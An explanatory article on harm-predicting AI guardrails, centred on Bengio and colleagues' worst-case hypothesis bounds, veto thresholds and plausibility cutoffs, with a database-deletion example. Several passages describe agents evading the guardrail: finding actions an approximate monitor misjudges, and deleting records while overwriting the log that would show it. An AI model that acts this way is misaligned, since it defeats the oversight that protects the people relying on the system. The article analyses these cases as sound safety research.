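# Harm-probability thresholds and worst-case hypothesis weighting in AI safety guardrails

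## What does a harm-predicting guardrail do, and which settings must be chosen?

In AI safety, a guardrail is a procedure that checks an AI system's proposed action or answer before it takes effect and can block it. A harm-predicting guardrail estimates the probability that the proposal will lead to a harm people have specified in advance, and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. People must choose this threshold and decide how to convert the predictor's uncertainty about how the world works into a single probability.

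Much of the theory comes from a group around Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The group built on a 2024 call by Dalrymple and colleagues for "guaranteed safe AI", meaning AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees like those engineers already give for some safety-critical systems. The scheme in that proposal has a world model, a specification of unacceptable states of the world, and a verifier that checks proposed actions against the specification. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked on the verifier, studying how to bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which account of the world is true. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would be trained to explain and predict events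 and to have no goals of its own. One of its three intended uses is as a guardrail on other AI systems. It would compute the probability of various harms from a candidate action and allow or block the action "based on our risk tolerances", which someone would have to set as a number.

Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design so far.

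LawZero is still developing the guardrail. On its home page in December 2026, it wrote "We are developing Scientist AI" and listed no guardrail that anyone could install. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that in July LawZero had about 40 staff, aimed first to build a tool that attaches to existing models, and had no settled view of the eventual product. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and to use Scientist AI first as the guardrail. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* put the two governments' support for researchers and computing at 300 million Canadian dollars, though LawZero says they committed "up to" that sum.

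The technical papers also show that the programme is at an early stage. The 2024 paper tests its veto rules on a simulated gambling game with ten options. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe preparing the training data by separating facts from people's claims about facts, but they give requirements for this step rather than a finished algorithm, and they leave its empirical validation to future work. Scale is another obstacle. At the launch, Bengio said that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. If he is right, the expensive work of scaling up the guardrail would remain even after a successful small demonstration.

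### One command on a live database

Suppose a company has an AI agent tidy up its customer database. The agent finds a table called "customers_old" and proposes a command that would delete it from the live database, which the website and billing use. The company has defined the harm event, H, as permanently losing customer records it still needs. The numbers that follow are invented.

The guardrail holds the command back and takes as input the proposed action and its context, meaning the current state of the database and the history so far. It then needs hypotheses, each of which is a complete probabilistic account of how the world produces the data (the 2024 paper calls this a "theory"). Two are enough for this example. One is that the table is an abandoned copy, and the other is that a billing program still reads it from time to time.

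Each hypothesis yields its own harm probability. In the simplest setting that Bengio and colleagues describe, one lists the states that could follow the action, multiplies the probability of each state by the probability that this state counts as harm, and adds up:

P(H | action, context, hypothesis) = Σ P(next state | action, context, hypothesis) × P(H | next state)

Suppose that under the billing hypothesis, a usable backup remains after the deletion with probability 0.4. Losing the table counts as H only if no usable backup remains, so the harm probability is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Under the abandoned-copy hypothesis it is 0.01, because even an abandoned copy may hold the only remaining record of an old order.

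The weight of each hypothesis depends on its prior, which is its probability before the data come in, and on how probable it makes the data. Here each hypothesis has a prior of one half, and the access log shows that no program has read the table for thirty days. A gap that long has probability 0.9 if the table is abandoned and 0.1 if the billing program uses it. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding probability gives 0.45 and 0.05. Rescaling these to add to one gives the posteriors, or probabilities after the data, which are 0.9 for the abandoned copy and 0.1 for the billing program.

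The guardrail has to produce one figure, either the posterior-average harm or the worst-case harm. The posterior-average harm weights each hypothesis's harm probability by that hypothesis's posterior, which gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069, or about 7%. The worst-case harm is the highest probability given by any hypothesis that is still plausible, which is 60% as long as the billing hypothesis counts as plausible. With the same evidence and a veto threshold C of 10%, a guardrail that uses the average releases the command and one that uses the worst case vetoes it.

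The fallback is what happens when the guardrail vetoes a command instead of releasing it to run. In the 2024 paper's experiments, the agent may choose again from the actions the guardrail has not rejected, and the episode ends if the guardrail has rejected them all. The 2026 design returns a special output, "noprediction", which can trigger a safe default policy. In the database case, the fallback might be to leave the table alone and pass the request to an administrator.

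### Probability and log-odds

The 2026 paper replaces the threshold on probability with one on the *increase* in risk, measured in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 and log-odds of about −4.6, while a probability of 50% means even odds and log-odds of zero. Doubling the odds always adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, whether the probability rises from 1% to just under 2% or from 50% to 67%. Log-odds therefore make changes in small probabilities visible when they would barely show on the ordinary probability scale.

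The guardrail in this design makes two forecasts, one of harm if the system releases the answer and one of harm if it withholds it. It subtracts the log-odds of the second forecast from those of the first, counts any decrease as zero, and withholds the answer if the rest reaches the excess-risk trigger, *a*. (Since a probability of exactly zero or one would have infinite log-odds, Bengio and colleagues clip probabilities slightly short of both ends.)

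In the database example, if the command raises the chance of losing the records from 0.5% to 6.9% on a healthy disk, the log-odds of loss rise by about 2.7. If the disk is already failing and the command raises the chance from 6% to 6.9%, the log-odds rise by only about 0.15. With a trigger of *a* = 1, the rule stops the command on the healthy disk but allows it on the failing one. A plain probability threshold would treat both cases the same, because the chance of loss with the command is 6.9% in each.

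Both forecasts in the 2026 paper's rule approximate the posterior average over hypotheses, whereas the 2024 paper's rule takes the worst case. The 2026 rule is still cautious, because a dangerous reading of the situation raises the average in proportion to its posterior, and the designers are meant to set *a* conservatively to allow for errors in the estimate.

### False vetoes and missed harms

A guardrail can make two kinds of error. A false veto blocks an action that would have been harmless, such as deleting the table when it really was abandoned. A missed harm is a harmful action that the guardrail allows, such as deleting the table when the billing program still needs it and the backup fails.

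Neither error proves that the forecast was bad. The guardrail has to act before the outcome is known, so it would make both kinds of error even if its probabilities were exact. For example, a guardrail with C at 10% will always release an action with a true harm probability of 7%, as its rule requires, and that action will do harm about seven times in a hundred.

Missed harms are also easier to notice than false vetoes. A missed harm leaves a broken billing run, whereas nobody can be sure what a vetoed command would have done unless they try it on a copy of the database. A company that adjusts its guardrail based on experience will therefore tend to learn more about missed harms than about false vetoes.

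### The settings

Several quantities in the example were stipulated. More data would have sharpened the posterior, but it could not have supplied the following.

| Setting | What someone has to decide | In the database case | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm event, H | Which outcome counts as harm | Permanent loss of records still in use | Decision rule, which puts the question to the predictor |
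| Prior | How probable each hypothesis is before the data | One half each | Predictor |
| Plausibility cutoff, α | How improbable a hypothesis may be and still count | 0.05 keeps the billing hypothesis, 0.2 drops it | Decision rule |
| Failure allowance, δ | How often the worst-case guarantee may fail | 0.01 | Decision rule |
| Veto threshold, C (or trigger, *a*) | How much estimated harm is too much | C = 10% | Decision rule |
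| Fallback | What happens after a veto | Table stays, an administrator decides | Decision rule |
| Period | How many actions, or how much time, a limit covers | One command, or a month of the agent's work | Decision rule |

The last column reflects a division central to the 2026 design, between the predictor, which makes forecasts, and the guardrail. The predictor's training must never reward it for the consequences of its predictions. The guardrail is supposed to take consequences into account, and it does so in ordinary program code outside the predictor, using explicit criteria that people can audit. A company can lower C from 10% to 1% without retraining anything or changing any forecast, but changing the prior may change every forecast.

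Bengio and colleagues treat H as a normative choice for humans to make, and write that it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. But they also require the training to give enough weight to questions about harm, and the predictor has to interpret whatever wording people choose, so H is not entirely separate from the predictor. They concede that an H able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), but reply that H need not be perfect for their purposes. That is more reassuring about training, where H is not used as a reward, than about vetoes, because the guardrail only stops what H covers. If H covers only the loss of records, a command that publishes every customer's address would pass. H is also a yes-or-no event, so losing ten records counts the same as losing ten million unless the designers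 write separate events.

Under favourable conditions, data eventually outweigh the prior. Bengio and colleagues show that if the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, and the true hypothesis is among the candidates with a prior above zero, its posterior tends to one. The result sets no limit on how long this takes. Some hypotheses also agree about everything observed so far. In the paper's example, H means "harm has occurred" under one hypothesis and "harm has been recorded as occurring" under the other. As long as the recording works, both fit the data equally well, and the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Data can distinguish the two hypotheses only once the recording fails, which is late for a guardrail meant to prevent harm.

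The choice of fallback can determine whether a veto is safe. Measuring risk relative to withholding an action assumes that withholding is the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues say that situations where abstaining carries its own risk need separate analysis. Such situations are common in database work. For example, the deletion may be the second half of a migration whose first half has already run, or the law may require the company to erase a customer's data by midnight.

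Whoever sets a threshold must also specify what it covers. If an agent runs a hundred commands, each with an independent 1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 63%. The 2026 paper therefore sets a limit, A_safe, on the extra risk of the whole deployment, separate from the trigger *a* for each release.

The remaining settings, α and δ, matter only to a guardrail that uses the worst case. In the example, α alone decides the outcome. At 0.05, the guardrail counts the billing hypothesis and blocks the command. At 0.2, it excludes that hypothesis, the worst case falls to 1%, and the command runs. The access log contains no evidence for choosing one value over the other. The guardrail does not use δ to compute a veto. δ is how often people will accept the true harm probability exceeding the worst-case bound, and the theorem behind the bound relates it to α and the prior of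 the true hypothesis. With a prior of one half, a δ of 0.01 requires an α below 0.005.

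## How does the worst case over plausible hypotheses bound the probability of harm?

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues motivate the worst case by imagining a committee of wise advisers. Each adviser has a complete theory of how the world works, and all the theories fit the available data equally well. One adviser has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Someone proposes a risky action and asks each adviser how likely it is to cause harm. Averaging the answers gives each adviser an equal vote, which can understate the risk when the correct adviser is in the minority. If nine advisers answer 0% and the correct one answers 50%, the average is 5%. Acting on the highest answer avoids this problem without anyone having to find out who is right, because the correct adviser's answer cannot be higher.

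The bound holds as long as the true hypothesis is among those considered. The difficulty is choosing which hypotheses to include. For almost any action, one can construct a hypothesis that fits the data and predicts disaster, so taking the worst case over all hypotheses would block almost every action. The theorems in the 2024 paper use posterior probabilities to choose a set that is small enough to allow some actions and still very likely to include the true hypothesis.

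An invented example with three hypotheses shows how the rules differ. The last column is each hypothesis's posterior multiplied by the probability, under that hypothesis, that a proposed action causes harm.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.0080 |

The products add up to 0.0105, which is the posterior-average harm.

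### Independent observations

The simplest theorem assumes i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) data, meaning each observation is drawn independently from the same fixed source. The posterior probability of the true hypothesis then tends to one, so after some number of observations it exceeds that of every other hypothesis.

The rule picks the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that hypothesis's harm probability as the estimate. In the example, C has the largest product, so the estimate is 0.40. Proposition 3.3 of the paper states that after enough observations, this estimate is never below the harm probability under the true hypothesis. To see why, suppose the rule picks a different hypothesis. Its product is at least as large as the true hypothesis's product, but its posterior is smaller, so its harm probability must be at least as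 large.

The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough. Bengio and colleagues note that the logarithm of the ratio between the true hypothesis's posterior and a rival's grows, on average, by a fixed amount per observation. That amount is the relative entropy between the two hypotheses, a measure of how differently they predict. If a coin is fair and the rival hypothesis is 90% heads, the logarithm grows by about 0.51 per toss on average, and the ratio grows a thousandfold in about 14 tosses. If the rival hypothesis is 51% heads, the average growth is about 0.0002 per toss, and the same increase takes about 35,000 tosses. A guardrail cannot check from the data whether it has passed the point at which the bound starts to hold.

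For any given action, the posterior average also converges to the true harm probability under these conditions. The advantage of the cautious rule is that, after enough data, it can err only by overestimating this probability, whereas the average can also underestimate it.

### Observations that depend on one another

An agent's actions change what it observes next, so its observations are rarely independent draws from a fixed source. Bengio and colleagues call this i.i.d. assumption unrealistic and prove a second set of results without it. The posterior probability of the true hypothesis may then never approach one, but for any failure allowance δ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that it never drops below δ times its prior (Proposition 4.2). With a prior of one half and a δ of 1%, there is a probability of at least 99% that the posterior never drops below 0.005.

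The reason is that if the true hypothesis generates the data, data that count heavily against it must be rare. Suppose the billing hypothesis is true in the database example, where each hypothesis had a prior of one half. With probability 0.1, the thirty days pass without a read, and the billing hypothesis's posterior falls to 0.1. With probability 0.9, the log contains a read, and the posterior rises to 0.9. The inverse of the posterior, which is one divided by it, starts at 2 and becomes either 10 or about 1.11. Its expected value after thirty days is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.11, which is 2 again.

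The same cancellation happens in general. An observation greatly raises the inverse posterior of the truth only if it is improbable under the truth, so the large rise and the low probability offset each other in the expected value. The inverse posterior is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never higher than its current value, whatever has happened so far. In 1939, Jean Ville proved that a nonnegative supermartingale has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k times its starting value. Setting k to 1/δ gives the result about the posterior.

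Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If nobody can expect to profit from holding a share, then the chance that its price ever rises a hundredfold is at most 1%. Otherwise an investor could profit on average by buying the share and selling it if its price rose a hundredfold.

Statisticians use the same reasoning to build confidence sequences, which are sets of candidates that, with a chosen probability, contain the truth at every point in time. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) derives one from Ville's inequality by dropping candidates that have predicted the data much worse than an estimate updated as the data arrive.

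The limit on how far the posterior can fall is also close to the best possible. In an example from the 2024 paper, the true hypothesis gives the first observation a probability of δ, a rival gives it a probability of one, and the two agree about everything observed afterwards. If δ is 1% and the truth has a prior of 0.1, there is a 1% chance that the first observation cuts the truth's posterior to about 0.0011, just above the limit of 0.001, and later observations don't change it. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a review of these methods, describes Ville's inequality as "quite tight" in practice.

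A bound on harm follows almost immediately. The true harm probability equals the truth's product divided by its posterior. The truth's product is no larger than the largest product of any hypothesis, and with a probability of at least 1 − δ its posterior is no smaller than δ times its prior. Therefore, with that probability:

true harm probability ≤ largest product / (δ × prior of the truth)

This is Proposition 4.3, which the paper calls the weak bound. In the example, the largest product is 0.008. With equal priors of one third on the three hypotheses and a δ of 1%, the bound is 0.008 / 0.0033, or 2.4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Accepting a δ of 10% lowers the bound to 0.24. If the true hypothesis had a prior of one in a million, a δ of 1% would give a bound of 800,000.

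### The plausible set

Bengio and colleagues get a more useful bound by discarding improbable hypotheses and taking the maximum over the rest. They rank the hypotheses from the highest posterior to the lowest. For each one, they sum its posterior and those of all the hypotheses ranked above it, and keep the hypothesis if its own posterior is at least α times this sum.

In the example, A's posterior is 0.90 out of a sum of 0.90, a share of 1. B's is 0.08 out of 0.98, a share of about 0.082, and C's is 0.02 out of 1.00, a share of 0.02. An α of 0.1 therefore keeps only A, and the worst-case harm is 0.001. An α of 0.05 keeps A and B, which raises the worst-case harm to 0.02, and an α of 0.01 keeps all three, which raises it to 0.40.

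The set always includes the top-ranked hypothesis. It is also finite for any α above zero, even if there are infinitely many hypotheses, because each one kept must add at least a fixed positive amount to a sum that cannot exceed one.

To see when the truth stays in the set, note that a posterior of at least α is always enough, since the sum never exceeds one. The truth's posterior stays at or above δ times its prior with a probability of at least 1 − δ. So if

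α < δ × prior of the truth,

then the truth remains in the set at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ (Proposition 4.4). The committee argument does the rest. As long as the truth is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true one (Proposition 4.5).

This guarantee covers every time step and every possible action at once, so an agent trying to get something harmful past the guardrail gains nothing by searching for an action on which the bound happens to fail. However, δ is the probability that the whole history is an unlucky one, not a failure rate per action. In an unlucky history, the guardrail might underestimate the harm of many actions in a row.

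### Three cutoffs and two thresholds

The example gives these verdicts for two values of the veto threshold C:

| Rule | Estimate | C = 0.01 | C = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.0105 | Veto | Release |
| Worst case, α = 0.1 | 0.001 | Release | Release |
| Worst case, α = 0.05 | 0.02 | Veto | Release |
| Worst case, α = 0.01 | 0.40 | Veto | Veto |

With an α of 0.01, the worst-case rule vetoes the action at both thresholds, as expected of a cautious rule. With an α of 0.1, it is more permissive than the average: its estimate is less than a tenth of the average, and at the threshold C = 0.01 it allows an action that the average would veto. About three quarters of the average comes from hypothesis C, which has a low posterior but a high harm probability. The average weights that hypothesis by its posterior, whereas the worst-case rule either counts it in full or ignores it.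 Calling the rule "worst-case" without giving α is therefore misleading.

The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. Suppose the designer replaces B with eight variants that differ in some irrelevant detail, each with a posterior of 0.01 and a harm probability of 0.02. The posterior average is still 0.0105. But at an α of 0.05 none of the variants passes the cutoff, so the worst-case harm probability drops from 0.02 to 0.001, and at C = 0.01 the verdict changes from veto to release, even though the world and the evidence are the same. The theorem still holds, because splitting a hypothesis also splits its prior, and the condition on α then requires a lower cutoff. But a designer who picks an α that seems reasonable, without applying the condition, isn't protected against this change in the verdict.

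### How small must the cutoff be?

Few reasonable-looking values of α satisfy the condition. If A, B and C had equal priors of one third, an α of 0.01 would satisfy it only for a δ above 3%, an α of 0.05 only for a δ above 15%, and an α of 0.1 only for a δ above 30%. In the paper's simulated gambling game, which starts with 1,024 equally probable hypotheses rather than three, the guarantee is empty once α reaches 1/1,024.

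If the truth has a prior of one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below one in a hundred million. With a top posterior of 0.90, a cutoff of α = 0.01 allows at most 11 hypotheses into the set, but a cutoff of one in a hundred million allows more than ten million. Adding hypotheses can raise the maximum but cannot lower it.

The condition depends on the prior of the true hypothesis, which a designer can't identify. A designer who writes the prior can in principle look up its value for any hypothesis, but nobody knows which hypothesis is true. If the truth is more complicated than expected, its prior may be a thousand times lower than the designer guessed, and the chosen α may be a thousand times too high. The theorem shows that a small enough α exists whenever the truth has a prior above zero, but it doesn't provide a way to check whether a particular α is small enough.

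In practice a larger α may often work. A true hypothesis with a prior of one in a million would typically start outside the set at an α of 0.01, but enough data could raise its posterior ten-thousandfold and bring it into the set. A company might have that much data before it deploys the agent. But Proposition 4.5 can't be used to confirm that the larger α works, because its condition depends on the prior and does not account for data observed since.

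Comparing each hypothesis's posterior with its own prior, instead of with a common cutoff, avoids having to guess the truth's prior. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* that the set of hypotheses whose posterior exceeds δ times their prior contains the true hypothesis at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. They apply the method to estimating the contents of an urn from successive draws, and find that the set is still valid, though wider, when the prior puts almost no weight on the truth.

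With a wider set of hypotheses, however, a guardrail could veto every command. A hypothesis might agree with the best scientific account of everything observed so far but add that the next command will destroy the database. Its prior might be one in a trillion, but it has predicted the data as well as the best account has. Its posterior has therefore not fallen relative to its prior, and the rule of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas keeps it in the set. A similar hypothesis can be written for any command, so in a broad enough class the worst-case probability of harm would always be close to one.

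A fixed α removes such hypotheses because their posteriors are tiny. But a true hypothesis that is complicated may also have a tiny posterior, at least early on, and so be removed too. I.i.d. data would eventually separate the two, but a guardrail has to decide before then. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, noting that some simple hypotheses might predict harm from harmless actions no matter how much data is observed. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help.

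### If the true hypothesis is missing

All of these results assume that the true hypothesis has a prior above zero. The 2024 paper gives an example of what can happen otherwise. A coin is fair, but the only hypotheses with any prior are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior never settles, and gets arbitrarily close to certainty in each of the two wrong hypotheses infinitely many times.

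This can make the worst-case rule fail. Suppose one hypothesis gives heads a 70% probability, the other gives it 30%, and heads means harm. The true harm probability is 50%, so a guardrail that keeps both hypotheses overestimates it at 70%. But with equal priors and an α of 0.05, the 70% hypothesis drops out after only four more tails than heads. The worst-case harm probability is then 30%, well below the truth. More data do not solve this, because tails will repeatedly get four ahead of heads.

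Bengio and colleagues point out that a weaker result holds for i.i.d. data when the truth is not among the hypotheses. The posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy. This is reassuring about predictions in general, but less so about rare harms. Suppose each observation records a coin toss and whether a harm occurred, where the coin is fair and the harm has a true probability of 1 in 10,000. Hypothesis A gives the correct probability of heads but puts the harm at 1 in a million. Hypothesis B gives the correct probability of harm but puts heads at 52%. The relative entropy from the truth is about 0.0004 for A and 0.0008 for B. The posterior therefore concentrates on A, which underestimates the harm a hundredfold, and any fixed α eventually excludes B.

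*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an anonymous 2026 draft, mainly criticizes this assumption. The online forum LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under its rule against text that a language model wrote or helped to write, so the draft carries no authority beyond its arguments. It accepts that the theorems are correct but objects that if the true hypothesis is missing, there is "no approximately-correct fallback, no graceful degradation". It also argues that the approach is circular, because checking the assumption would require verifying that one of the system's hypotheses models the world correctly in every respect relevant to harm, which restates the safety problem that the bound was supposed to solve.

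The complaint about degradation is right about the harm bounds but slightly too strong for i.i.d. data, where the posterior at least moves towards the closest hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues give a better answer to the charge of circularity in the 2026 paper, although they do not address the draft. They allow hypotheses to be causal models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics and computer code. They argue that every known scientific model can be expressed in this form, based on the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted claim that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation. If so, the language only has to be broad enough to express the right world model, and nobody has to inspect a particular model and certify it as adequate. The theorems also require a countable set of hypotheses, which the draft names as a further limitation, and the set of all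 finite programs meets this requirement because one could number them one by one.

This is a good reason to think that the truth is in the class, but it makes choosing α much harder. With so many hypotheses, most must have very small priors, and Bengio and colleagues propose a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a hypothesis. If each additional bit halves the prior, a hypothesis of 20 bits has a prior of about one in a million. A hypothesis of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so with a δ of 1%, α would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰³. A complete account of how the world produces the data would surely be longer than 1,000 bits. A designer can restrict the class to keep the priors larger, but this increases the risk of leaving out the truth.

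The safety theorem in the 2026 paper measures a predictor's danger by the ideal posterior, and the paper does not claim a bound on the true probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues write that their theorems do not settle whether this posterior adequately recognises the relevant hazards. The 2024 paper suggests instead deriving bounds from partial explanations, much as people tell cautious stories about what could go wrong without modelling everything else. That might remove the need for one hypothesis that is correct about the whole world, but the paper lists it as an open problem and gives no theorem.

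### Computing the worst case

The theorems also assume exact posteriors, which Bengio and colleagues describe as typically intractable to compute, so a real guardrail would approximate them with a neural network. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio writes that more computing power brings these estimates closer to the exact posterior even without more data. He considers this a strength of the approach because the bounds could improve as AI systems get more computing power.

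The worst case is harder to approximate than the average. One can estimate an average by drawing hypotheses at random in proportion to their posteriors, because a hypothesis that rarely comes up usually contributes little. But a maximum can depend entirely on one rare hypothesis. In the example, a hundred random draws have a 13% chance of missing C, which would lower the estimated worst-case harm from 0.40 to 0.02 or less. Finding a hypothesis with a posterior of one in a hundred million would take about a hundred million draws on average.

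The guardrail would therefore have to search for dangerous hypotheses each time the agent proposes an action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network in advance to generate cautious but plausible hypotheses quickly. They acknowledge that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

Approximation also weakens the protection against a scheming agent. With exact posteriors, the bound holds for all actions at once, so it applies whichever action the agent chooses. An approximate guardrail may be accurate on most actions and badly wrong on a few, and an agent under pressure to get its actions approved could learn to find those few. Bengio and colleagues raise this possibility and leave open how to correct for it.

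### When the record of harm is wrong

Even with exact posteriors and the right hypothesis among those considered, the data may be wrong about when harm occurred. As long as harm is recorded correctly, no data can distinguish the hypothesis that H means actual harm from the hypothesis that H means recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent could exploit the difference by steering towards an unusual state in which harm occurs but isn't recorded.

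Here the worst-case rule has an advantage over the average. Suppose an agent proposes a command that deletes customer records and also overwrites the log that would show the loss. The command's harm probability is 0.9 under the hypothesis about actual harm and zero under the hypothesis about recorded harm. If their posteriors are 0.01 and 0.99, the posterior average is 0.009, and a guardrail with C at 0.01 allows the command. A million correctly logged commands beforehand would not have changed this. A worst-case guardrail with an α of 0.005 keeps both hypotheses, uses the higher probability of 0.9 and vetoes the command, even if its data contain no examples of an agent tampering with a log.

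More generally, the probability that the set contains both hypotheses at every point before the recording first fails approaches one as α approaches zero. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the system could try to avoid even the first instance of tampering if the hypothesis about actual harm also treats tampering as harmful. This requires a low enough α, which again raises the problem of the unknown prior. At an α of 0.02, the guardrail in the example would drop the hypothesis about actual harm and release the command.

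The argument applies only until the recording first fails. After that, the hypothesis about recorded harm is the one that predicts the data correctly, so the posterior shifts towards it, perhaps dramatically. The theorem's guarantee then no longer covers the hypothesis people care about, because it applies to whichever hypothesis generates the data. A guardrail that missed one successful act of tampering would therefore be more likely to miss the next.

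## Is worst-case weighting a claim about the evidence or a choice about risk?

In the database example, the worst-case guardrail blocks a deletion at a risk of 60%, although the average risk is about 7%. The difference could reflect evidence about the database or somebody's decision to be careful. Nobody should reduce a difference that reflects the evidence just because vetoes are inconvenient, but if it reflects a decision, the people who would bear the losses and delays have a claim to make it. There are good arguments for both answers, and they mostly concern different steps of the calculation.

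### The case that it is about evidence

Worst-case harm is an upper confidence bound, which is a standard way to report data. Suppose 300 patients take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect. If the true rate were 1% or more, the probability of seeing no cases would be below 5%. A statistician can therefore report an upper bound of just under 1% with 95% confidence. The calculation doesn't depend on how much anyone fears the side effect, so the drug's maker and its critics would get the same figure. The bound is higher than a best estimate would be. A statistician who began by treating every rate as equally probable would now estimate the next patient's chance of the side effect at 1 in 302, or about 0.33%.

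The theorem behind the worst-case rule gives a bound of the same kind, with the failure allowance δ in place of the statistician's 5%. Whether the bound holds doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Bengio and colleagues took the question from risk management, where people often need to limit a risk without knowing the process that produces it.

The worst-case figure also preserves information that the average loses. Suppose that, for a second database, thousands of similar deletions have shown a steady loss rate of 6.9%, and nobody has found a way to predict which ones go wrong. The average risk is 6.9% in both examples, but the worst-case figure is 60% in the original and 6.9% in the second. This difference reflects what an engineer could still find out. In the original, they could read the billing program's code and learn whether the risk is 1% or 60%, while in the second there is nothing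 further to look up.

Another argument for worst-case weighting is that it can be less sensitive to the choice of prior than averaging. In the original example, the two hypotheses each had a prior of one half, mainly because nobody had a better estimate. If the billing hypothesis had started at 0.2 instead, its posterior would be about 0.027 and the average harm would fall from 6.9% to 2.6%. With an α of 0.01, the worst case stays at 60% under either prior. But with an α of 0.05, the lower prior removes the billing hypothesis and the worst case drops to 1%.

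The committee argument for the worst case makes the average look bad by picking the one case in which it is too low. In that case, the nine advisers who saw no risk pulled the average down to a tenth of the correct adviser's figure. But if each adviser is equally likely to be correct, then nine times out of ten the true risk is zero and the average is too high. Over all ten possibilities, the errors cancel out. Giving the underestimate more weight than the other nine errors assumes that underestimating harm is worse than overestimating it, which is a judgment about how bad each error is rather than how likely.

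### What the evidence leaves open

The drug trial's upper bound depends on the confidence level. It is about 0.8% at 90% confidence and about 1.5% at 99%, and both figures are correct. If a regulator refuses any drug whose bound exceeds 1%, this drug passes at 90% and 95% but fails at 99%. The 300 results give no reason to prefer one confidence level over another. Similarly, for a guardrail, the theorem shows which values of α suit a given δ under a given prior, but someone still has to choose δ.

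A correct bound also doesn't determine what to do. A company could accept that the chance of losing its records is at most 60% and still run the command, because it thinks the likely figure is much lower. Comparing the bound, rather than the average, with the veto threshold C is a policy the company adds to the theorem.

That policy is pessimistic in only one direction. Suppose the agent proposes to install a security patch, and the harm event H is a website outage. Under one hypothesis, the patch is compatible with everything and has a 1% probability of causing an outage. Under a second, it conflicts with the billing program and the probability is 40%. Under a third, the patch is also compatible, but criminals know about the flaw and will probably steal the customer records unless the company installs it. The worst-case rule blocks the patch because of the second hypothesis. The third has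 no effect on the verdict, even if it is more probable than the second, because the rule uses the worst case for harm from acting but not for benefits lost by not acting. This difference would be hard to explain if the rule were only a response to uncertainty about the world.

Reading worst-case figures as degrees of belief can also make those beliefs inconsistent. In the database example, the highest probability of harm is 0.60, under the billing hypothesis, and the highest probability of *no* harm is 0.99, under the abandoned-copy hypothesis. These add up to 1.59, but the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Someone who took both figures as fair prices for bets paying $1 would pay $1.59 for a pair of bets that together always pay $1.

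A defender can reply that nobody intended the two maxima as a single set of beliefs. They are the ends of a range. The highest probability of no harm is 0.99, so the lowest probability of harm is 0.01, and the plausible hypotheses put the probability of harm somewhere between 0.01 and 0.60. This reply is sound, and it also shows where the attitude to risk comes in. Once α is fixed, the range from 0.01 to 0.60 describes the hypotheses and the data, and it favours neither caution nor boldness. An optimist could compare the lower end with C and release the command. A pessimist compares the upper end and vetoes it. They agree about the evidence and differ only in which end of the range they use. (Decision theorists have rules for each attitude and for mixtures of the two.)

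This leaves α itself, which determines how wide the range is and is harder to classify.

### How much evidence is enough to drop a hypothesis?

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question since the 1950s under the name of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, where the seriousness of each error affects how much evidence is enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that this judgment depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

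A guardrail makes this kind of judgement when it applies the plausibility cutoff. At an α of 0.2, it drops the billing hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true, and calculates as if that chance were zero. Rudner's argument therefore applies before the estimate reaches the veto threshold, whether the guardrail reports the maximum or the whole range, since both methods use α. A guardrail that reports the posterior average drops no hypotheses, so it avoids the problem at this step.

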